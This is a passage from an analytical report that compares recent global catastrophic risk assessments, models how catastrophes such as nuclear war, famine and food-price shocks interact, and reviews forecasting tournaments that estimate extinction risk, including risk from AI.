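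The Global Challenges Foundation now asks specialists to write about one risk each. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids, but not natural pandemics. Orback, in *Welcome to the Global Challenges Foundation's (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, writes that the man-made risks "cannot be addressed in isolated silos", although each of the five risks has its own section.

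Comparing the five does produce one useful observation. According to the World Academy of Art and Science's summary, governments coordinate their response to asteroids but have nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth system, which the foundation considers a higher risk. Seeing this gap only required comparing the institutions, without a model of how the risks interact.

Nearly all these bodies agree that the threats are closely connected, but they share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Rockström wrote for both the Cascade Institute and the foundation. William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist, helped write the 2018 classification and later led a horizon scan with Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute.

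### Counting years of healthy life

The most quantitative recent assessment comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal *The Lancet* set up in 2022. Its leaders were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs a large health-statistics institute at the University of Washington. They presented the results at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

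The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It set the threshold for a major threat at one billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, twice the roughly 500 million caused by Covid-19. Accounts differ on what the billion refers to. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, describes it as avoidable harm, while Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes Kanem describing it as the harm expected in the commission's reference scenario. A threat that could do enormous harm that no policy would prevent would count as major under the second description but not the first.

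The final list has 17 threats. The commission gave two of them a category of their own because they have "extinction potential": malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 are:

- air pollution, smoking, high alcohol use, high blood pressure and obesity
- childhood malnutrition, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing
- antimicrobial resistance and natural pandemics
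- low educational attainment, income inequality and the collapse of international health aid
- climate change and conventional war

For each threat, the researchers modelled a best and a worst plausible future and took the gap between them as the harm that policy could prevent. Obesity came first among the 15 threats, with 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs, equivalent to the harm from about 46 Covid pandemics. That figure also includes the effects of poor diet and lack of exercise. Low educational attainment and income inequality came next.

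The size of such a gap depends on how far apart the modellers place the two futures and how broadly each threat is defined. If the commission had listed diet, inactivity and body weight separately, each would have had a smaller gap, and another threat might have come first.

The researchers calculated each burden separately, so adding the 17 figures together would not give a reliable total. Suppose a man who smokes, drinks heavily and has high blood pressure dies of a stroke that removing any one of the three would have prevented. Each calculation would count his death as avoidable, so the sum would count it three times. A sum can also be too low, because a pandemic that arrived just after the collapse of health aid might kill many more people than the two separate estimates suggest.

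Dockrill reports that the commission strongly emphasises how connected the threats are. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, for example, describes obesity and poor mental health as making people more vulnerable to other threats. This is plausible, since obesity made Covid-19 more dangerous, but a burden calculated for obesity alone leaves out this added vulnerability.

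There is no historical record from which to model extinction, so the commission used forecasts. According to Anderson, it drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which forecasters with a record of accuracy put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put it at 3%. These estimates cover AI in general, but the threat on the commission's list is malicious use of AI. A specialist in AI safety would ask why the list leaves out the case that worries Ord most, in which people lose control of an AI that nobody meant to be harmful.

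A biologist would find other gaps. The list covers natural pandemics and biological weapons made with the help of AI, but an engineered virus that accidentally leaked from a laboratory would fit neither heading well. The commission left out mirror life because nobody has made it and its effects are too uncertain to quantify. That rule is reasonable for a table of DALYs but bad for choosing priorities, because the best time to stop mirror bacteria is before anyone makes them.

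The commission also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100. This omission is safer for asteroids, because estimates of the risk from supervolcanoes vary much more.

Kanem called the commission's definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", but Euronews mentioned only two of the 17 threats in its headline, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026), along with an outcome the commission considers improbable.

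### Asking what others have overlooked

A month after the Lancet Commission reported, *One Earth* published the horizon scan led by Dal Prá and Sutherland. A horizon scan is a structured search for problems that have had little attention so far. This one looked for emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophic risk. Cremades (2026), one of its authors, gives the definition of that risk as roughly anything that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy or government. The second half of that definition is very broad, because it would include a severe disruption of energy supplies that killed few people.

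The work took place in 2024. As *What could go wrong?* describes it, 32 scientists submitted global issues that they thought were "flying under the radar". That produced 96 candidates, and the group reduced them to the 15 that most members considered most important. The experts' scores put them in this order:

1. AI in nuclear weapons systems
2. States that lack the capacity to govern
3. Failures that cascade through the food system and cause famines
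4. Displacement by climate change during a worsening polycrisis
5. Uncertainty about how much carbon the ocean will keep absorbing
6. A declining ability to establish together what is true
7. Much more powerful surveillance states
8. AI in biological arms races
9. The loss of any shared truth as AI-made material spreads
10. Collisions between objects in orbit
11. The collapse of trade networks when important hubs are destroyed
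12. Political radicalisation caused by ecological damage
13. Extreme heat over large regions
14. Autonomous weapons without enough oversight
15. Termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if solar geoengineering suddenly stopped

The group ranked AI in nuclear weapons systems first because it could leave leaders less time to think, reduce human oversight, and let a cyberattack cause an accidental launch. Nuclear war itself did not qualify for the list because it was hardly a neglected danger in 2024, and the same may be true of loss of control over AI. The ranking therefore shows what the group most wanted other people to notice, rather than which threat to humanity is greatest.

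Cremades counts five of the 15 issues as mainly about AI and six as mainly about climate change. He also points to drivers that many of them share, including fragile supply chains, ecological breakdown, authoritarian government, the reckless deployment of powerful technology, and institutions that cannot coordinate. Food security comes up especially often, because extreme heat, changes in the ocean, nuclear winter and the loss of a trade hub would all reduce the food supply. He concludes that stronger states and a more robust food system would protect people from many risks at once.

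The scan's main figure links issues that share a category, such as food security. Two issues in the same category may share a cause or a victim, or may only concern the same subject. The figure doesn't show how strong a link is or which issue makes the other worse. The advice about food is still good, because it requires only that several hazards threaten harvests, and specialists in heat, oceans and nuclear winter have separately found that they do.

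The entries are also different kinds of things. A collision in orbit is a hazard, a weak state is a vulnerability, and famine is a harm that either might cause. The sixth and ninth entries are nearly the same problem, and the fourth assumes a polycrisis. Lawrence and colleagues criticised government risk lists for much the same confusion.

The choice of panel probably influenced the result too. Arnscheidt, Cremer, Kemp and Manheim, who wrote the 2024 preprint with others, had all already argued that societies' weaknesses deserve more attention. A panel of virologists and weapons engineers would presumably have submitted a different set of 96 issues.

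Cremades notes that several of the 15 issues have since reached the news, including record heat, autonomous weapons in active wars, and closed shipping chokepoints that threaten the trade in food and fertiliser. This is mildly encouraging, but all of them were visible trends in 2024. A better test would be to compare how much trouble the 15 issues and the 81 that the panel rejected had caused a few years later.

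### A yearly survey of opinion

The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that gets most of its money from large companies, publishes the best-known list of global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, covers the current year, the next two years and the next ten. It is based on a survey of people in business, government, universities and civil society.

For the current year, the survey asked each person to choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale". Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use trade, finance and technology as weapons, got 18% of the votes, and armed conflict between states got 14%. Because the question is about likelihood, a supervolcano would never rank near the top, however many people it could kill. And because each person could choose only one risk, a risk that everybody considered the second most likely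 would get no votes.

The other two rankings are of severity:

| Rank | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geoeconomic confrontation | Extreme weather |
| 2 | Misinformation and disinformation | Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse |
| 3 | Societal polarisation | Critical change to Earth systems |
| 4 | Extreme weather | Misinformation and disinformation |
| 5 | Armed conflict between states | Harmful outcomes of AI |

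Harmful outcomes of AI rank only 30th in the two-year list, according to a digest by Atelier Horizons. The rankings also change quickly from year to year. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the two-year list. Every environmental risk got a lower severity score than it had a year earlier, according to the Forum's press release, carried by the news site Scoop, although the climate had not become safer. The survey measures respondents' worries, and the Forum attributes the fall to short-term worries displacing long-term ones.

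The Forum also asks respondents how risks are connected, and draws their answers as a map. Inequality has the most connections, followed by an economic downturn. The map records opinions, so it doesn't show which risks cause which. Inequality may rank first partly because it is so broad that almost anyone can connect it to war, illness or political unrest. An asteroid impact would affect all three far more severely, but few respondents are likely to think of it.

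The World Economic Forum writes that geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict are closely interlinked, and that when one becomes more severe it affects the other. Most historians would accept that. A planner would also need to know how much a trade war raises the chance of armed conflict, which can't be determined from a survey of general opinion.

Surveys can be more informative than this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who thought a risk would probably be minor but had a 5% chance of being catastrophic could express both judgements. The same person would have to choose another risk in the Forum's one-choice question, and their answer would not record the 5% chance.

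That study also shows how much depends on the definition of a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then found in a pilot test that existing estimates already put the damage from AI above it. They raised the threshold to $100 billion for the main survey, so losses that would have counted as a catastrophe in the pilot no longer did.

### Why obesity can rank beside nuclear war

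All three assessments stress that the risks are connected, but they fail to calculate how the connections affect the total risk.

| | Lancet Commission | *One Earth* scan | World Economic Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Large health losses that policy can change | Neglected contributors to a global catastrophe | Likely crises in 2026, and severe risks over two and ten years |
| Source of the numbers | Health models, with forecasters' odds for extinction | Scores from a panel of scientists | Survey of leaders and experts |
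| Treatment of interactions | Calculates each threat separately | Groups issues under shared categories | Maps the links that respondents perceive |
| First place | Obesity, among the 15 threats without extinction potential | AI in nuclear weapons systems | Geoeconomic confrontation (2026 and two years), extreme weather (ten years) |

The lists differ mainly because their makers asked different questions. Obesity ranks very high in a count of avoidable DALYs because it already harms hundreds of millions of people, policy could change how many it harms in future, and doctors have good data on it. But the *One Earth* panel had no reason to include it, because it is not neglected in the panel's sense and could not kill a quarter of humanity in a single disaster.

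The choice of measure can change how risks rank even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. If extinction took an average of 40 healthy years from each of the eight billion people now alive, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. The expected loss from extinction through AI would then be about 1.3 billion DALYs at the forecasters' probability of 0.4%, and 9.6 billion at the specialists' 3%. Both are well below the 23.1 billion for obesity. The comparison is rough, because the obesity figure is the difference between two modelled futures, but it shows how a health economist could accept the AI specialists' estimate and still rank obesity first.

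Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would reverse the order, because obesity has almost no chance of causing extinction. Someone who counts future generations might reverse it too. A thousand years with eight billion people alive is eight trillion years of life, and a 0.4% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 32 billion years. That exceeds the figure for obesity, provided that this century's progress against obesity would not also benefit people living after 2100.

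DALYs leave out people who are never born. Fewer births even look like an improvement, because a smaller population has less illness. Part of the benefit that the commission attributes to education comes from slower population growth. This is harmless for a health minister planning hospitals, because fewer patients need fewer beds. But it makes DALYs unsuitable for comparing obesity with extinction, because there would be no illness to count after extinction.

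## How strongly catastrophic risks affect one another

The Lancet Commission, the *One Earth* panel and the World Economic Forum didn't measure how strongly the risks affect one another, so their work doesn't show whether the links are strong enough to change anyone's priorities.

### How large a link has to be

Suppose disaster A has a 20% chance of happening this century. Disaster B has a 1% chance if A doesn't happen, and A would triple it. B's total chance is then

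0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%

Without A it would be 1%, so A contributes 0.4 percentage points. Ord's formula for a risk factor gives the same answer. If A has probability *a*, B has probability *b* without A, and A multiplies *b* by *m*, the formula becomes

a × b × (m − 1)

Even if A tripled the risk of B, preventing A would remove less than a third of that risk. To account for half of it, A would have to multiply the risk by 6, or by 21 if A had only a 5% chance of happening.

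A smaller multiplier can change how A ranks against an unrelated threat. Suppose disaster C would be as bad as B and has a 0.5% chance. A's contribution to B exceeds the whole risk from C once the multiplier passes 3.5. An analyst who knew only that the multiplier was between 2 and 10 couldn't say whether A or C deserved more attention. If a condition affects many risks, an even smaller multiplier can matter. If A raised ten separate 1% risks by half each, it would add a combined five percentage points.

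Many people distrust arguments that one catastrophe could lead to another, because they often rely on long chains of events. Five steps that each have a 50% chance have only a 3% chance of all happening. An online essay, *Systemic Cascading Risks*, answers that society is a network, so a shock can travel by many routes. This is a fair reply, since with twenty independent routes of five steps each, the chance that at least one is completed is 47%. If all twenty began with the same step, such as a ban on grain exports, the chance would fall to 36%, and preventing that step would block them all. The risk therefore depends on how many routes exist and how much they overlap, which researchers seldom know.

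### From nuclear war to famine

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. The estimate comes from a series of linked models. The modellers assume that burning cities send a certain amount of soot into the upper atmosphere. They use a climate model to calculate how the soot would change sunlight, temperature and rain, and crop and fishery models to calculate how much food would be lost as a result. They then calculate how many people the remaining calories could keep alive.

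| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of the same size | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Russia and the United States, with allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

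In the smallest war, calories from the world's main crops fall by an average of 7% over five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. In the largest war, they fall by about 90%.

In this case, the link between war and famine does change how the risk ranks. The explosions in the largest war kill about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in the countries modelled, which is below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but the resulting famine kills about 80%.

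But the number of deaths depends heavily on what people do. The figures in the table, including the 2.5 billion people who starve after the war with 500 weapons, assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain they would have fed to animals. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after that war.

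*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reviewed this research for a United Nations panel, with help from an organisation that studies emergency foods such as seaweed. Some of the studies it covers suggest that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Other studies predict severe disruption to trade even after a smaller war. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, a far milder shortage, governments copied one another's export bans.

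The beginning of the chain is also uncertain. Jehn reports that estimates of how well modern cities burn vary so much that their implications range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Most studies use the same few climate simulations. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects, but outsiders can't easily get the data and code to check their work. Nobody has yet calibrated crop models for such dim light. The models are too optimistic in some ways because they omit shortages of fertiliser and pesticides, which could cut production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold.

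The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by the United States Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own. It thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the scenario in which five billion people starve. It also found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. For example, five steps that could each be wrong by a factor of 2 could make the result wrong by a factor of 32 if every error pointed the same way, or typically by a factor of about 5 if the errors were independent.

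### The food and energy crises of 2008 and 2022

Evidence from real crises is firmer, but it concerns much smaller harms. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (Gambhir, Albert and colleagues, 2025) traces how energy and food prices rose together in 2008 and again in 2022.

Before the 2008 crisis, demand for energy was growing while ageing oil fields yielded less energy for each unit spent on extraction. Oil prices surged, and farmers paid more for fuel and fertiliser. Expensive oil also made biofuels more attractive, so some farmers grew crops for fuel instead of food. A long drought in Australia reduced the grain supply further. Financial speculation then made food prices more volatile, and export restrictions pushed them higher. Even a year earlier, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN's food agency had not foreseen the rise.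 Gambhir and colleagues consider the link between energy and food prices well established, but they acknowledge that researchers dispute the importance of many of the other factors.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted energy and grain supplies when food prices were already rising after the pandemic. Energy, including the energy used to make fertiliser and pesticides, can account for 40–50% of the variable costs of growing crops in rich countries, so a doubling of energy prices could raise those costs by almost half. Gambhir and colleagues report that over 60 million more people were in food crisis in 2022 than in 2021. They don't estimate how many of these people would have had enough to eat if energy had stayed cheap, which is the figure needed to measure how strongly energy prices affected hunger.

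From these two crises they derived a method with seven steps, which analysts can repeat or take in a different order:

1. Describe each system, including who profits from it and who is exposed. In the food system, a few large trading companies hold much of the power, and people in importing countries are vulnerable.
2. Map the links between systems, such as the effect of gas prices on fertiliser.
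3. List possible responses, from local grain stores to replacing gas with renewable energy.
4. Look for side effects and weaknesses in those responses. New terminals for imported gas, for example, may replace Russian supplies but keep a country dependent on gas for longer.
5. Write storylines of how a crisis might spread or subside, with and without the responses.
6. Simulate the storylines, where suitable models exist, to estimate how likely and how large the harm is.
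7. Carry out the responses, monitor the results and revise the earlier steps.

Only the sixth step could produce a multiplier, and Gambhir and colleagues found no existing approach that captured everything important in the two crises. They also warn of the hawkmoth effect, in which a model goes wrong because it omits a process that is minor today but later becomes dominant.

They report that the method would have captured most of what mattered in the 2008 and 2022 crises. That is weak evidence in its favour, because they designed it around those crises. A full assessment could take months, so they suggest using the steps at least as a checklist. This could help an agriculture ministry notice that it had overlooked gas prices, but it wouldn't show whether food shortages deserve more money than pandemics.

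### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, a trade chokepoint. According to *Hormuz Blockade* (Rahman, 2026), almost a third of the world's supply of urea, an important fertiliser, and around half of its sulphur had passed through the strait.

The Irish Times (2026) reported in *UN agency chief warns of coming food crisis due to Iran war* that by June farmers around the world were delaying planting because fuel and fertiliser cost so much. Its source was the head of a UN agricultural fund, who said that "Hunger is driving conflict and conflict is driving hunger". In July crop prices reached a three-year high, which Prior (2026), in *Hormuz Closure And Black Sea Attacks Drive Crop Prices To Three-Year High*, attributed to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, attacks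 on Black Sea shipping and extreme weather together. In October a UN official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks to let fertiliser through the strait (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*).

The effect on the world's food supply has so far been modest. The UN's food agency, the FAO, reported on 4 December that food prices in November were 5.4% higher than a year earlier. They were still 17.6% below their March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). The FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be 1.7% smaller than the last, at 3,000 million tonnes, still slightly more than it expects the world to use. Plentiful American maize helped lower cereal prices in November, though rice prices rose 4.8% during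 the month.

These figures suggest that the food system can absorb considerable disruption, at least for one season. Even if the closure caused the whole fall in the harvest, which is unlikely, the loss would be about a quarter of the one modelled for the smallest nuclear war. But world averages don't show how badly poor countries that import most of their food are affected. The closure may also do more damage in 2027, because the next harvest will be smaller if farmers can't afford fertiliser now. The FAO reports that high costs are discouraging wheat planting in several major producing countries. South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize, partly because they expect bad weather from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

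### Climate change as a contributor

Climate change differs from disaster A because it is already happening, so only its multiplier is in doubt. At the upper end of Ord's guess, climate change contributes one percentage point, which means it raises the other risks by about 6% overall. It would have to raise them by 25% to contribute as much as his estimate for engineered pandemics, and multiply them by 2.5 to match his estimate for AI.

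Whether climate change belongs near the top of the list may therefore depend on whether the true figure is closer to 6% or 25%. Researchers have no way to tell, because they can't observe a world with the same technology and politics but no warming.

Researchers can measure some smaller links. *Systemic Cascading Risks* cites research finding that a minor conflict is twice as likely to become a civil war after a year of very low rainfall. If such droughts came one year in five, they would raise the average chance of escalation by a fifth. That is a large effect for the countries concerned, but a civil war would become a global catastrophe only if it drew in nuclear powers or set off something equally destructive. The rainfall research doesn't estimate how often that would happen. Jehn's review mentions an argument that climate change will probably increase the risk of nuclear war, but doesn't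 give a figure for the increase.

People could also respond to the changes the essay projects for food and migration. In one projection, maize yields fall by about 24% while wheat yields rise by about 17%. The author expects the world to grow enough food overall and worries more about getting it to the people who need it. Climate change may force about 216 million people to move by 2050, but adaptation and prevention together could reduce that number by up to 80%.

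### Past societies under several stresses

The database of more than 150 past crises in *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) includes outcomes such as uprisings, civil wars and the killing of rulers. In *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis*, a review of this work, Jehn reports that around half of the crises ended in some kind of civil war but only about 5% in some kind of collapse.

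Similar stresses often led to different results. The Ming dynasty in China fell amid famine, epidemics and unrest during a long cold period, while the Ottoman Empire survived decades of famine and plague. China's Tang dynasty fell without any major environmental stress that historians can identify. England and France both had severe political turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s, during a cold century of failed harvests and recurrent epidemics. But France had a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was better, while England avoided revolution in those years through reform.

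Hoyer and colleagues attribute such differences to three pressures that build up over decades: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for a few powerful positions, and a state that is running out of money. A drought or epidemic does more harm where these pressures are high. The theory supports the view that a society's condition matters as much as the hazard, but researchers are still working to measure how strong the effect is.

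The 5% figure is encouraging, but it can't show how much worse two stresses are than one. To measure that, researchers would have to compare societies that faced one stress with societies that faced several, including those that avoided crisis and so don't appear in a database of crises. *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the data, concluded that there is no typical societal crisis, which makes an average even less useful for prediction. Past collapses were also regional, so survivors could often move or trade elsewhere.

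### Interactions that lower risk

A crisis can also make later disasters less likely. Jehn reports that in the historical data, reforms followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution and 23% of those that didn't. *CRISES AVERTED*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, studies a few societies whose leaders responded to growing unrest with reforms.

The recent food crises led to some cooperation too. After 2008, governments and aid agencies improved how they collect data on hunger, and the United Nations set up a task force to coordinate its response. In 2022 the Black Sea Grain Initiative, an international agreement, allowed Ukraine to export grain by sea during the war, and Gambhir and colleagues cite evidence that it reduced the harm. But they also report criticism that governments did little after 2008 to make the food system more resilient. Donors gave about $12 billion for food emergencies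 in 2022, up from $3.5 billion in 2008, but the share of appeals they met fell from 92% to 61%.

A disaster might also lower risk by slowing a dangerous activity. Suppose again that A has a 20% chance and triples the 1% risk of B, but would also halve a 10% risk from some new technology by wrecking the industries that develop it. The chance of A then adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of B and takes 1 point off the risk from the technology, so the combined risk from the two falls by 0.6 points. A would still do harm of its own and might only delay the technology, so this is no reason to welcome it. But an analyst who looked only for links that make things worse would wrongly conclude that A raises the other risks.

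Few researchers look for cases where one crisis eases another. *The Global Polycrisis and Health Inequalities* (2025) describes a polycrisis as a set of crises that "alter and intensify one another", which excludes crises that ease each other. Gambhir and colleagues do include risks that subside in their storylines, and they criticize other analyses for rarely considering how people's responses dampen a crisis. The National Academies also want future models to represent both amplification and relief. Because so few people have studied the question, the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such effects are rare.

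### Whether any chain reaches extinction

The deadliest chains have the weakest evidence, because researchers can measure only what has already happened.

| Link | Main kind of evidence | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices to food prices | Measured | Over 60 million more people in food crisis in 2022, from all causes |
| Closure of Hormuz to food supply | Measured for 2026, forecast for 2027 | World food prices up 5.4% in a year, from all causes |
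| Drought to civil war | Measured | Chance of escalation doubles |
| Several stresses to the collapse of a society | Historical records | About 5% of recorded crises |
| Nuclear war to famine | Modelled | Up to 5.3 billion people without food |
| Climate change to existential catastrophe | Individual judgement | 0.1 to 1 percentage points |

Nobody has shown that any of these chains would end in extinction. In the worst modelled war, with no food trade, roughly a billion people would still have enough to eat. Australia would fare better than most countries, largely because its wheat would survive the cooling.

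A second disaster would therefore have to kill the survivors of the first. By Ord's estimates, a nuclear war would have to make an engineered pandemic about seven times as likely, raising its chance to almost 1 in 4, for the link between them to add one percentage point to existential risk. Survivors would have fewer hospitals and vaccines, but also fewer laboratories in which to make a virus and fewer flights to spread it.

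## Whether generalist forecasters match specialists

Nobody can measure the most important links between catastrophes, so estimates of them depend on judgement. Researchers have compared the judgement of generalists and specialists for about forty years, mostly on questions whose answers become known within a year or two.

### Short-range forecasts

In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that such deep disagreement left it unclear what made them experts.

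Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 professional commentators and advisers, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question was whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave each answer the same chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news.

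This counted against specialists' forecasts, but it didn't show that anyone else could do better. The stronger evidence for generalists came from a competition that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Competitors gave probabilities for events such as the euro falling below $1.20 within a year. Such tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, an 80% forecast would score 0.04 and a 20% forecast would score 0.64.

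Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, the competition lasted four years and produced over a million forecasts on 500 questions, and the project's best forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than those of four rival teams. The most accurate participants, who became known as superforecasters, were volunteers from many occupations, and few were specialists in what they forecast.

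*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) attributes roughly a tenth of the project's advantage in the competition to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. Training, teamwork and statistical methods of combining forecasts also helped. The competition is therefore good evidence for well-organised groups of generalists, but weaker evidence for individual generalists.

Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, an economist who works with Tetlock, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger said that in some fields, ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts' or perhaps more so. He also said that most of what researchers know about forecasting comes from events with a true probability between 20% and 80%. Almost everyone puts the probability of human extinction well outside that range.

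### A tournament about extinction

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, explains why ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for this subject. Forecasters learn whether they were right only after decades, if at all, and it is hard to find earlier events that would show whose forecasts are likely to be right. Tetlock, Karger and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

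The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and had 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Hadshar's account of the AI forecasts swaps these two numbers. This must be a mistake, because Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which is more than the swapped total of 80.

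The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. They discussed and revised them in teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Every participant estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

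The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes to people whose arguments their teammates found most useful. A reward for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the distant questions they paid people for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid this way forecast short-range events about as accurately as people whose pay depended on the events themselves, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the XPT's headline figures are participants' own stated beliefs, for which the organisers did not directly pay them.

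### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert 20%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe higher for nuclear war than for AI, at 4%, and lower for natural pathogens, at 1%, and engineered ones, at 0.8%.

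The table shows the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100. Ord's figures cover the period to 2120 and also include disasters that humanity survives but never recovers from.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 16.7% |

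For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that threat. There were only about ten nuclear specialists, so another ten could easily have given a different median.

Experts and superforecasters agreed where they had a record to work from. Their estimates for natural causes are almost identical. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a critique of the tournament on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that they also agreed about the extent of global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. Their large disagreements concern things that have never happened. This pattern makes it unlikely that experts simply exaggerate every danger, or that superforecasters play every danger down.

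Superforecasters' estimate of the total risk of extinction is about twice the 0.47% sum of their estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes. Medians from separate questions needn't add up, and each person answered the question about the total independently. Still, the difference could include threats nobody has named or the combinations that polycrisis researchers worry about, though we can't tell which from these figures.

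Participants who considered one threat likely tended to consider the others likely too. Karger suggests that participants differed in how fragile they thought the world was. People who think one system connects all the threats should expect this pattern, since anyone who believes that system is weak will give a higher estimate for every threat. A gloomy temperament would produce the same pattern, and Karger sees no way to tell the two explanations apart.

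The XPT's superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasting, but most have not studied these threats. The dispute about existential risk is more often about generalists like Ord, who have studied all the threats but have no such record. The organisers did separate general existential-risk researchers from specialists in a given threat and experts in other fields, but the general researchers' estimates are the least precise. For total extinction risk, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their median was about five times the lower end, compared with three times for other experts and twice for superforecasters, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament therefore can't settle whether spending a career studying all the risks improves anyone's judgement of them.

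The disagreement matters for some decisions and hardly at all for others. Clancy used the biological forecasts to ask whether faster science does more good than harm, and the answer depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. The Lancet Commission likewise had to report two figures for AI. But when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters apparently thought a little more work could achieve a lot because the field was small, even though they put the risk at well under 1%.

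### Why so few people changed their minds

At the start, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had about halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. The gap may not have narrowed because of persuasion, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

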